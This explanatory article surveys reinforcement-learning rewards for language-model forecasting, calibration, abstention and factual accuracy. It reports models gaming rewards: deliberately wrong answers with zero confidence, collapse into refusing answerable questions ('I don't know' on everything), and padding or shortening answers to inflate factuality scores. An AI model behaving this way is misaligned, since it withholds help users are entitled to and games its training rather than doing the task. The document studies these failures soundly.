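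Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that market prices are the better target when there are few similar events to learn from, and outcomes are better when there are many. For an event with a true probability of 30%, a single outcome has a root-mean-square error of about 46 percentage points. If market prices for such events were consistently 10 points off, the average of about 21 outcomes would be equally accurate, and the average of more outcomes would be more accurate. They also describe a compromise from earlier work, which accepted any forecast between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome.

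### Training a model to search

GPT-OSS-120B received its articles with the question, so it couldn't increase its reward by finding better ones. *AlphaBet* includes the search in training. It gave GLM-4.5-Air tools to search a dated news archive, read articles and run calculations before assigning a probability to each possible outcome. The model trained on 1,028 Polymarket events and forecast most of them at several dates before they resolved, for a total of 3,965 forecasting tasks. The reward for each forecast was its negative Brier score, with small penalties for invalid formats.

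Such a model can lose score in two ways. It may miss useful articles, or it may report the wrong probability given the articles it has read. *AlphaBet* calls these losses the information gap and the reporting gap. For a yes/no question under the Brier score, let *a* be the probability that the whole archive supports, *e* the probability that the articles the model has read support, and *r* the probability it reports. Then

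average lost score = average of (*a* − *e*)² + average of (*e* − *r*)²

Suppose the archive supports a forecast of either 60% or 30%, depending on the contents of one article, and both are equally likely. A model that misses the article can justify a forecast of 45%. If it reports 50%, its information gap is 0.15² = 0.0225 and its reporting gap is 0.05² = 0.0025, for a total of 0.025. A direct calculation gives the same total. The forecast of 50% is off by 10 points in one case and 20 in the other, and the average of 0.1² and 0.2² is 0.025. The two gaps add up to the total because *e* is the average of *a* over all the cases in which the model would have read the same thing.

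Finding the article would therefore raise the expected reward by 0.0225 if the model reported equally well afterwards. This training deducts no reward for searching, although it limits the model to 200 tool calls per forecast. A paid forecaster needs a gain larger than the cost of her research, but here any gain favours searching if training can detect it.

The main test, Forecast-Dojo, has 230 later events with an average of about eight possible outcomes each. Its Brier score sums the squared errors over all outcomes and ranges from 0 to 2, so the scores aren't comparable with those for GPT-OSS-120B.

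| Forecaster | Brier score | Most likely outcome correct |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess over the outcomes | 0.771 | 22.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 41.6% |
| After OpenForecaster training | 0.765 | 42.8% |
| After AlphaBet training, one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% |
| After AlphaBet training, several dates, with notebook | 0.630 | 49.3% |
| After AlphaBet training, several dates, no notebook | 0.626 | 50.5% |
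| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 50.0% |

Training raised the model's gap over a uniform guess from 0.040 to 0.145, which brought it level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second test, FutureX, the model's Brier score fell from 0.612 to 0.528. Training on several forecast dates per event instead of one helped most when the outcome was far off. It improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days ahead and by 0.017 for those made within three days.

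The notebook let the model carry notes from one forecast date to the next, but it did not improve results, probably because the reward on each date depended only on that date's forecast. A note that improved a later forecast did not raise the reward for the answer that contained it, so training did not directly reward useful notes more than useless ones.

*AlphaBet* reports something similar for search with OpenForecaster, an earlier training method adapted to the same model. OpenForecaster supplies a fixed set of articles with every training question, so searching can't earn any reward. When given search tools for the test, the trained model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 before training. Its Brier score on Forecast-Dojo was also worse than the untrained model's. Part of that loss may come from its answer format, which gives a probability for only one outcome, so the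 rest is spread evenly over the others in scoring.

To find out whether AlphaBet training had improved the search or the forecasts, the team saved the articles the model found before and after training. They then gave each set to several models that couldn't search.

| Model making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
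| GLM-4.5-Air after AlphaBet training | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

Every model did better with the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016. These included two models from other companies, so the new articles contained more useful information and didn't just suit the trained model's habits. The change in reporting had an effect about four times as large. With the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by 0.058 to 0.060.

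The trained model was also better by about 0.035 when neither model had any articles. If this advantage carries over to forecasts with articles, it accounts for nearly half of the total improvement of 0.074 in this test. Better use of the articles would then account for about a third, and better articles for a fifth. The full system improved by 0.105 in the main test, but the two tests score unusable answers differently. The main test gives them the worst possible score, while the article test replaces them with a uniform guess.

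### How standardisation changes the reported probability

Both studies use a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing can reverse the reward gap between a truthful forecast and an overconfident one, because it scales the rewards by a different amount when the event happens than when it doesn't.

The effect is easiest to see with two answers per group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that standardisation then preserves only which answer did better, and discards by how much. Suppose the true probability is 60%, and the model forecasts 60% in one answer and 90% in the other:

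| | Forecast of 60% | Forecast of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier reward if the event happens | −0.16 | −0.01 |
| Brier reward if it doesn't | −0.36 | −0.81 |
| Expected Brier reward | −0.24 | −0.33 |
| Average advantage after standardisation | −0.20 | +0.20 |

The truthful forecast of 60% has the higher expected reward, by 0.09. But after standardisation, the better answer in each group gets +1 and the worse one gets −1. The 90% forecast scores better whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. Standardisation makes the large penalty for being confidently wrong the same size as the small bonus for being confidently right.

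Larger groups have the same problem in a less extreme form. All the answers in a group face the same outcome, so their rewards have one standard deviation if the event happens, σ₁, and another if it doesn't, σ₀. Dividing by these changes how much each outcome counts. If the true probability is *q*, training pushes the forecasts towards

target = (*q*/σ₁) / (*q*/σ₁ + (1 − *q*)/σ₀)

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) derives approximately this result for yes/no questions. *AlphaBet* extends it to several outcomes and proves it for very large groups. The target equals the true probability only if the two standard deviations are the same.

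They usually aren't. Suppose the model's forecasts cluster around *m*, with a small standard deviation *s*. If the event happens, the Brier reward is −(1 − *r*)² for a forecast *r*. Its slope at *m* is 2(1 − *m*), so σ₁ is about 2(1 − *m*)*s*. If the event doesn't happen, the reward is −*r*², and σ₀ is about 2*ms*. Substituting these into the formula and converting to odds gives

target odds = *q*/(1 − *q*) × *m*/(1 − *m*)

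The log score gives the same formula because its slopes at *m* have sizes 1/*m* and 1/(1 − *m*), which are in the same ratio.

If an event has a true probability of 60% (odds of 1.5) and the model already reports 60%, the target odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69%. Once the forecasts reach 69%, the target moves to 77%, and then to 84%. The target keeps moving in this way unless the true probability is exactly 50%. A base-rate forecast is also unstable. If the true probability is 27% and the model reports it, the target is 12%, and when the model reaches 12%, the target becomes 5%.

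The distortion can be small at first, because σ₁ and σ₀ are similar when the forecasts are spread evenly across the scale. It grows as the forecasts concentrate on one side of 50%. With more than two outcomes, standardisation can also flatten the probabilities or move them between outcomes.

Bereket and Leskovec confirmed the drift in a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own true probability. Standard GRPO pushed the forecasts to the lowest or highest value allowed, 1% or 99%, depending on which side of 50% the true probability lay. Calibration error was 0.239 with standardisation and 0.002 without it. They then trained the language model Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. Calibration error was 0.292 with standardisation and 0.036 without it, even though the model picked the right side of 50% about equally often (67% and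 68% of cases).

*AlphaBet* reports the same comparison for a model that searches the news. These are its Brier scores on Forecast-Dojo after 39 training steps:

| Training reward | With standardisation | Without standardisation |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Invalid answers explain some of the difference under the Brier reward, where models trained with standardisation gave 121 in 3,188 forecasts and those trained without it gave 3. They can't explain the difference under the log reward, where the counts were 10 with standardisation and 13 without. The models trained without standardisation also did better on valid answers alone. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how often the outcome they rated most likely was correct, but the standardised models were so overconfident that their Brier scores were close to the 0.771 of a uniform guess. Both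 rewards came from scoring rules meant to favour truthful forecasts, but standardisation, a routine step in the algorithm, removed almost all of the gap between the models' scores and that of a uniform guess.

### Do outcome rewards encourage base-rate forecasts?

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) says that rewarding only outcomes may encourage base-rate forecasts "under some training setups", but cites no experiment for this. Lee and colleagues worry instead that forecasts will drift towards 0% or 100%, because a model can earn reward for a confident guess without searching or reasoning well. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) makes the more general point that a lucky guess can be right and a well-supported forecast wrong, so outcome rewards may reinforce either shortcut.

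Some results do fit the base-rate claim. Reduced bias accounted for the largest part of GPT-OSS-120B's improvement under all five rules, and the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the untrained one, which suits a question set where most events don't happen. AlphaBet training improved forecasts even when the model had no articles to read. In both cases, the model learned something about questions in general that it could apply without studying the specific question.

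*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) comes closest to a direct demonstration, using an artificial task. A model sees a familiar key fail, then splits a bet between the key and a hammer. Before reinforcement learning, the models hedged in about the same proportions as the text they had learned from. Outcome rewards usually made them bet more heavily on the better tool, and closed 74% to 95% of the shortfall from the best possible policy. But when the hammer was rarely needed, the rewards strengthened the preference for the key, because the models had seldom tried the hammer at the right moment and training had few successes to reinforce. The same starting model could learn to switch to the hammer with one group size and fail to learn it with another.

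A model that rarely produces the informative answer can therefore end up giving the usual one, even when the informative one earns more. That didn't happen on the news questions. All five trained versions of GPT-OSS-120B had a discrimination of at least 0.735 and a Brier score of 0.173 or lower, whereas a constant forecast would have had a discrimination of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.204. Training with the Brier reward also increased the estimated information in the forecasts.

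The article test in *AlphaBet* is stronger evidence because it compares scores with and without the articles. A model that had learned to ignore the articles would score about the same either way. With the articles found after training, the untrained model scored 0.115 better than it did with none, and the trained model scored 0.137 better, so the trained model relied on the articles more.

Drift towards the extremes has better experimental support than drift towards the base rate. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, this model called it extremely unlikely and answered 0.000.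 Without standardisation, only 7.9% of forecasts were in the extreme ranges, but some answers contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. For a third model, trained on 100,000 additional questions with penalties for such text, 13.1% of forecasts were in those ranges.

The fall from 39.3% to 7.9% is what the analysis of standardisation predicts. But these percentages alone can't show which model forecasts best, since someone who always gave the base rate would make no extreme forecasts.

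Repeated training on the same questions is another cause. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained their model on each question only once, because going over past questions again led it to learn the outcomes themselves. For a model that remembers an outcome, 0% or 100% is the highest-scoring forecast, but the memory doesn't help with new questions. The warning from Lee and colleagues applies best here. On new questions, a proper scoring rule penalizes unsupported confidence. Reporting 0% when the true probability is 27% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.073. For rare events the penalty is much smaller, only 0.0009 for reporting 0% instead of 3%, so some forecasts of exactly zero could persist even in well-designed training.

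The two kinds of lost score also show when a base-rate forecast would earn more than an attempt to use the evidence. If *b* is the base rate among comparable questions, then under the Brier score

reward gap over the base rate = average of (*e* − *b*)² − average of (*e* − *r*)²

Using the evidence increases the model's reward only if the evidence shifts the correct probability away from the base rate by more than the model's typical error in estimating that probability. Suppose the articles usually justify a shift of 5 percentage points, but the model's estimate is typically off by 10. The gap is then 0.0025 − 0.01 = −0.0075, so training would favour the base rate until the model got better at interpreting the articles. If the articles justify a shift of 20 points, the same error leaves a gap of +0.03. The average gap can therefore be well above zero even though base-rate answers still earn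 more reward on questions where the evidence is weak.

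## Rewarding stated confidence and "I don't know"

Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't change the weather, a language model that states how likely its answer is to be right can make that answer wrong on purpose. If training rewards accurate confidence too much and correct answers too little, the model gets the most reward by writing useless nonsense and accurately reporting zero confidence in it.

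Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, designed a reward that avoids this. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes an answer and then its confidence, a number *q* between 0 and 1. A program compares the answer with the known solution, and the reward is

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.8, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64.

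Suppose an answer is right with probability *p*. The second term is the Brier reward and the first doesn't depend on *q*, so the best confidence to state is *p*. The expected squared error is then *p*(1 − *p*), which leaves

expected reward = *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the reward gap between it and a real attempt is *p*², which is positive whenever the model has any chance of being right. The gap is tiny on hard questions. When *p* is 0.1, it is 0.01, compared with 0.1 under a reward for correctness alone, so the confidence term removes nine-tenths of the incentive to try.

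Replacing the Brier reward with the log score at equal weight changes the result. The expected reward of an honest attempt becomes

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence still earns 0, because ln 1 = 0. The reward gaps between an honest attempt and a deliberate error are:

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | RLCR | Correctness plus log score |
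|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 27% | 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

With the log score, the deliberate error earns more expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Below 27%, getting better at the question lowers the model's expected reward.

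Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also give the invalid answer −1 with zero confidence. The version trained with the log score did this on nearly every question and had 0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.00. The version trained with the Brier score had 34.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.02.

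The log version did not collapse on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. But the main test questions came with both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, while two-thirds of the training questions lacked at least one. The comparison could therefore miss a collapse limited to the hardest questions.

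### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They compared RLCR with ordinary training that rewards only correctness.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
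| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training on mathematics gave a similar result. Accuracy was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% with the correctness reward, while calibration error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward.

The *p*² formula applies only to a model that already states accurate confidence, and the untrained model was far from doing so. A model that always claims 100% confidence earns 1 or −1 on each question, so if it is right less than half the time, it does worse than deliberate failure, which earns 0. On HotpotQA, the untrained model had an accuracy of 0.397 and a Brier score of 0.53, for an average reward of about −0.13. Giving up on every question would have earned more, but lowering its confidence to 40% on the same answers would have raised its reward further, to about 0.16. After training, its reward was 0.41.

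Stating the same confidence on every question would achieve about five-sixths of RLCR's improvement in Brier score. The score was 0.37 after correctness-only training and 0.21 with RLCR, while a model that is right 62.1% of the time and always states 62.1% confidence would score 0.235. As with base-rate forecasts of news events, the reward for distinguishing one case from another is much smaller than the reward for getting the average right. The model trained with RLCR did learn to distinguish cases to some extent, since the chance that a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.69, compared with 0.50 after correctness-only training.

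The correctness term was essential. When Damani and colleagues started from a model already trained for accuracy and rewarded only its calibration, accuracy fell to zero and the model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

### Which confidence rewards a model can exploit

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards keep a model from gaining by answering wrong on purpose. They let the reward be any function *f*(*q*) of the stated confidence *q* for right answers and any function *g*(*q*) for wrong ones. The reward must be proper, and *f*(*q*) must be at least as large as *g*(*q*) when *q* is close to zero.

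Under a proper rule, the lowest confidence is the critical case because an honest model's expected reward grows most slowly there. That reward changes with *p* at a rate of *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*), and *f* never falls and *g* never rises as confidence increases. At zero confidence, RLCR gives right and wrong answers the same reward of 0, so it meets the condition with no margin and its gap starts out flat. With the log score, the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero.

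A designer can widen the gap by rewarding correctness more. If a right answer gets 1.5 before the squared error is subtracted, the gap becomes *p*² + 0.5*p*, or 0.06 instead of 0.01 at a 10% chance of being right. Another option is to give the confidence term less weight. Tan and colleagues tested a log score multiplied by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. With that weight, deliberate errors score higher than real attempts only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3%. But the smaller weight also weakens the incentive for accurate confidence. Stating 60% when the truth is 50% lowers the expected reward by about 0.004, compared with 0.01 under RLCR.

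Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with many such rewards. Their results on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, show how accuracy varied with the size of the gap. The gaps below are calculated from the reward formulas, assuming the model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly.

| Reward | Gap over a deliberate error | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
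|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.40 | 53.1% | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 × log score | 0.27 | 53.3% | 40.6% | 42.6% |
| Variant lenient on overconfidence | 0.22 | 53.2% | 40.5% | 41.7% |
| RLCR | 0.16 | 51.1% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Variant strict on overconfidence | 0.12 | 49.5% | 36.1% | 39.1% |
| Hybrid of Brier and log scores | 0.09 | 33.1% | 22.6% | 29.2% |
| Correctness minus 2 × squared error | −0.08 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
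| Correctness plus log score | −0.27 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy was about the same for gaps of 0.22 and above, fell slightly as the gap shrank to 0.12, and dropped sharply at 0.09. The hybrid reward meets all the conditions for preventing a model from gaining reward through deliberate errors, yet the model trained with it lost much of its accuracy. The small gap may not be the only reason, because the hybrid also has unlimited penalties for confident errors, which are severe for a model that starts out overconfident. On the other datasets, the rewards with positive gaps all gave similar accuracy.

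Models can also exploit a reward only on the questions they are likely to get wrong. If the squared error counts twice, the expected reward of an honest attempt is *p*(2*p* − 1), where *p* is the chance of being right. This is negative when *p* is below 50%, so a deliberate error then gets a higher reward. On a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, accuracy on easy questions was 53.0% with this reward and 62.7% with the correctness reward. On hard questions, accuracy was 9.6% and 21.0%, a much larger relative loss. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence.

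### Training the answer and the confidence separately

Another remedy is to stop the confidence reward from affecting the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had the model write its answer first, treated that answer as fixed, and trained only the confidence, using the log score. On TriviaQA, the calibration error of Llama-3-8B fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. However, this training doesn't reward the model for finding better answers.

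*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) trains the solution and the confidence assessment at once but gives each its own advantage. The correctness reward changes only the solution text, and the confidence reward changes only the assessment text. The reward gap between a solution with a 10% chance of being right and a deliberately wrong one is then 0.1, compared with 0.01 under RLCR.

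Under the Brier reward, a wrong solution with a sensible confidence of 30% scores −0.09, while a right one with a sensible 60% scores −0.16. This difference is little evidence of which confidence was better judged, so Pavlenko and colleagues compare the confidence on a wrong solution only with the confidence on other wrong solutions to the same problem, and likewise for right ones. This works less well if a group contains very few right or very few wrong solutions.

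Training on a single sum of the log score and correctness often led the model to refuse to answer and report very low confidence. With separate advantages, the log score worked, but more slowly than the Brier score. After 512 training steps, Qwen2.5-7B reached 69.7% accuracy on a mathematics test with the log score and 75.1% with the Brier score. The log score version reached 76.7% after 1,024 steps. With the Brier score, separate advantages did about as well as RLCR on the 7-billion-parameter models. On a 3-billion-parameter model, they halved the calibration error from 0.059 to 0.030, with accuracy 0.8 points lower.

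### When "I don't know" should earn more than an answer

"I don't know" is uninformative, but readers may prefer it to an answer that is probably wrong. If so, answering should get a higher reward than abstaining when the model is likely enough to be right, and a lower reward otherwise.

Ordinary grading awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* more on average than "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Even a date picked at random, which is right about once in 365 tries, scores higher on average than "I don't know" under this grading. Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the main tests of language models grade this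 way, so developers who optimize for them encourage guessing. They recommend changing how those tests are scored instead of adding separate tests for false statements.

A penalty for errors can put the change of sign wherever the designer wants it. In the scheme from Kalai and co-authors that Tan and colleagues build on, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −*t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the confidence above which the model should answer. The gap is

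*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

When *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The gap is 0.20 when the model has an 80% chance of being right, but only 0.04 when it has a 76% chance.

Distinguishing the average reward for answering from that for abstaining by two standard errors would take about 7,300 independent questions at a 76% chance of being right, and 256 at 80%. A harsher penalty doesn't make it easier to tell which side of the threshold an answer is on, because it increases the spread of the rewards as much as the gap. However, making the wrong choice very close to the threshold loses little reward, so a designer may not mind.

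This scheme is closely related to RLCR. Multiplying all its rewards by 1 − *t* gives 1 − *t* for a right answer and −*t* for a wrong one, so the gap becomes *p* − *t*. If a model faces every threshold from 0 to 1 and answers whenever its stated confidence *q* exceeds the threshold, adding up the rewards and doubling the total gives 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. These are RLCR's rewards, so RLCR trains the model for every threshold at once, while an abstention reward trains it for only one.

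Researchers have tried many different rewards for abstaining. In general, a model should answer if its chance of being right exceeds

(reward for abstaining − reward for a wrong answer) / (reward for a right answer − reward for a wrong answer)

| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
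| 1 | −1 | 0.3 | 65% |
| 1 | −4.5 | 0 | 82% |
| 1 | −100 | 0 | 99% |

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 100 in medical diagnosis and 1 in homework help. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the reward at 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and varies the reward for abstaining. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a model a fixed reward for abandoning a question partway through its reasoning, and this reward controls how often the model gives up.

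### Models that stop answering

These rewards can teach a model to abstain even on questions it could answer. *KARL* (2026) reports that with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, abstentions rose rapidly early in training, and models often ended up abstaining on every question. Learning then stopped because every answer in a group earned the same reward.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen even with a penalty against drifting from the reference policy. Suppose the model answers a question with probability *a* and abstains otherwise. The push from the reward on this choice is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*) times the reward gap, and the pull back towards the reference policy also contains the factor *a*(1 − *a*). This factor falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the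 time, so the pull that should restore answers weakens with the push as answers become rare.

The collapse begins if answering every question would earn a negative average reward. Training then lowers the model's general tendency to answer, on easy questions as well as hard ones. The model would keep answering the easy ones if it could learn a completely separate decision for each question. As it answers less, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve seems to show progress.

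The mathematical results cover simplified models, and Che and colleagues say that they don't cover ordinary language models. Their evidence about language models comes from experiments. Within ten training steps, the penalty made a model with 1.5 billion parameters stop answering questions that it could still solve. A model with 7 billion parameters later began answering again, which is possible under the theory, but this was a single run.

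GRPO's standardisation, which can make forecasts overconfident, can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose a wrong answer loses 4.5 points, which sets the threshold for answering at 82%. In a group of eight with seven abstentions and one answer, the lone answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Once abstention dominates, standardisation therefore lowers the threshold from 82% to 50%. An answer with a 70% chance of being right then has an average advantage of about +1.06, although the designed reward gap is −0.65.

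A small experiment by the blogger kalomaze, described in *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, produced over-abstention in a different way. Kalomaze wanted to stop Qwen3-8B from inventing details about researchers who don't exist. The reward came from a learned score with no upper limit, and the training set had unequal numbers of real and invented people. The model increasingly denied knowing real people too. In a later run, kalomaze balanced the two kinds of question and rewarded scores that matched the range found in good answers, and the problem went away. Because kalomaze made both changes at once, the experiment can't show which one mattered.

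### Keeping models willing to answer

One approach is to vary the reward for abstaining from question to question. *TIAR* (2026) estimates the model's chance of being right, *p*, from its other attempts at the same question. It then bases the reward for abstaining on the expected loss avoided minus the expected gain given up, which is 1 − 2*p* when right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. At a 30% chance of being right, abstaining would earn 0.4 and answering would earn −0.4 on average, so the gap is twice as large as with a fixed reward of 0 for abstaining. The threshold below which abstaining earns more than answering is still a 50% chance of being right.

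*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, also gives a higher reward for abstaining on questions the model usually gets wrong. It adjusts this reward during training, lowering it towards −1 if the model refuses too often and raising it towards 1 if it refuses too rarely. This adjustment responds directly to a collapse, whereas a fixed reward stays the same however many questions the model refuses.

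*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses questions labelled in advance as answerable or unanswerable. On an answerable question, "I don't know" earns −1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so even a wild guess scores better than abstaining. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3, or 1.0 if the model also explains correctly what information is missing. The gap between an informative refusal and a bare one is therefore 0.7. Suppose a model can't tell which kind of question it has, but would be right half the time if the question were answerable. A bare "I don't know" then has a higher expected reward than answering only if the question is more than 83% likely to be unanswerable. With a correct explanation, that threshold falls to 60%.

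Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model always answers and states its confidence, and earns a correctness reward plus a strictly proper score, as in RLCR. After training, the developer sets a confidence threshold and withholds answers that fall below it. Training can get stuck with a model that always abstains, but not in the same way with one that always states zero confidence. If the model's true chance of being right is 60%, for example, its expected Brier reward rises steeply as its stated confidence moves up from zero. In their experiments, the method improved accuracy and calibration while also raising the share of questions answered. Damani and colleagues also found that a model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining had a calibration error of 0.31 when they later made it answer and state its confidence, compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

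Choosing a threshold afterwards works only if the confidences rank the answers usefully. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many questions a model could answer while keeping errors to 5% of the answers given. On mathematics, a model trained with RLCR could answer only 0.8% of the questions within that limit, although its overall accuracy was 73.1%. It mostly gave round numbers such as 0.8 or 0.9, which don't separate the safest answers from the merely good ones. The Brier score does little to discourage this, because it penalizes small errors in confidence only slightly.

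The CARE method pools answers to different questions and finds the confidence threshold above which the error rate stays within a chosen limit. It then rewards right answers with confidence above the threshold and wrong answers with confidence below it, and the reward grows with the distance from the threshold. If the threshold stayed fixed, this would encourage 100% confidence in any answer more likely right than wrong. But CARE recalculates the threshold from current answers and also rewards stating varied confidence levels.

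CARE raised the share of mathematics questions the model could answer at a 5% error rate to 42.4%, from 16.3% without the threshold reward. Accuracy stayed at 73.1%. On HotpotQA, the share rose from 34.7% under RLCR to 74.7% under CARE. For a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, the share rose from 0% on both tasks to 58.2% on HotpotQA but only 0.7% on mathematics.

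## Rewarding long answers for factual accuracy

A biography or a medical explanation can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so developers can't grade it as simply right or wrong. They have a language model split the answer into separate claims and check each one against a document or web search results. The reward depends on how many claims the evidence supports. The model being trained can increase this reward by making fewer mistakes, but also by saying less or by adding true statements that nobody asked for.

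### Generic replies in early chatbots

An earlier form of this problem appeared in the mid-2010s in chatbots that learned to imitate film subtitles and Twitter conversations. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues asked one such model "What are you doing?", "What is your name?" and "How old are you?". Its most likely reply to all three was "I don't know". Four stock phrases made up 32% of the model's replies to film dialogue.

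*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) points out that "I don't know" is a plausible reply to almost any question. Informative replies also split their probability among many alternatives. Suppose 5% of people answer "I don't know" when asked their age, and the other 95% are spread evenly over 50 ages. Each age then has a probability of 1.9%, so "I don't know" is the most likely single reply even though almost everyone gives their age.

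Li and colleagues changed how the chatbot chose among possible replies. They scored each reply by

log *p*(reply given the message) − λ log *p*(reply)

where λ sets the penalty for replies that are common in general. With λ = 1, the score measures how much likelier a reply is after this message than after others. If "I don't know" makes up 0.45% of all replies, it is 11 times likelier after the question about age. If "Twenty-five" makes up 0.01% of all replies, it is 190 times likelier, so it now wins.

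Human judges told to prefer specific replies rated a version of this method modestly above the standard one. But the method penalizes ordinary fluent language as well as empty phrases, and this sometimes led to ungrammatical replies. It also rewarded replies that were merely unusual. For example, when a film character said "I'm losing my grip", the method replied "I'm the only one in the world". *Learning from Perturbations* (2021) reports that optimizing this kind of score often failed to make replies more informative.

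### Why the share of true claims favours safe answers

Suppose someone asks for a biography of a lawyer. A safe answer is that she studied law, practised law and had clients. All three claims are true, but the reader could have guessed them. A specific answer contains twelve claims about her education, cases and career, and ten of them are true. If the reward is the share of claims that are true (factual precision), the safe answer scores 1 and the specific answer scores 0.833.

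Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, note that a model can state one correct fact far more easily than 50 facts without a mistake, although both answers have perfect precision. They designed a reward with three terms:

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ ln(1 + *F*) + μ × win

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second term rewards detail, and in the third, "win" is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

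Leaving out the third term, the two biographies earn:

| Reward | Three safe claims | Twelve specific claims | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of true claims | 1.000 | 0.833 | −0.167 |
| *F*/(*T* + 1) | 0.750 | 0.769 | +0.019 |
| *F*/(*T* + 1) + 0.01 ln(1 + *F*) | 0.764 | 0.793 | +0.029 |
| *F*/(*T* + 1) + 0.1 ln(1 + *F*) | 0.889 | 1.009 | +0.120 |

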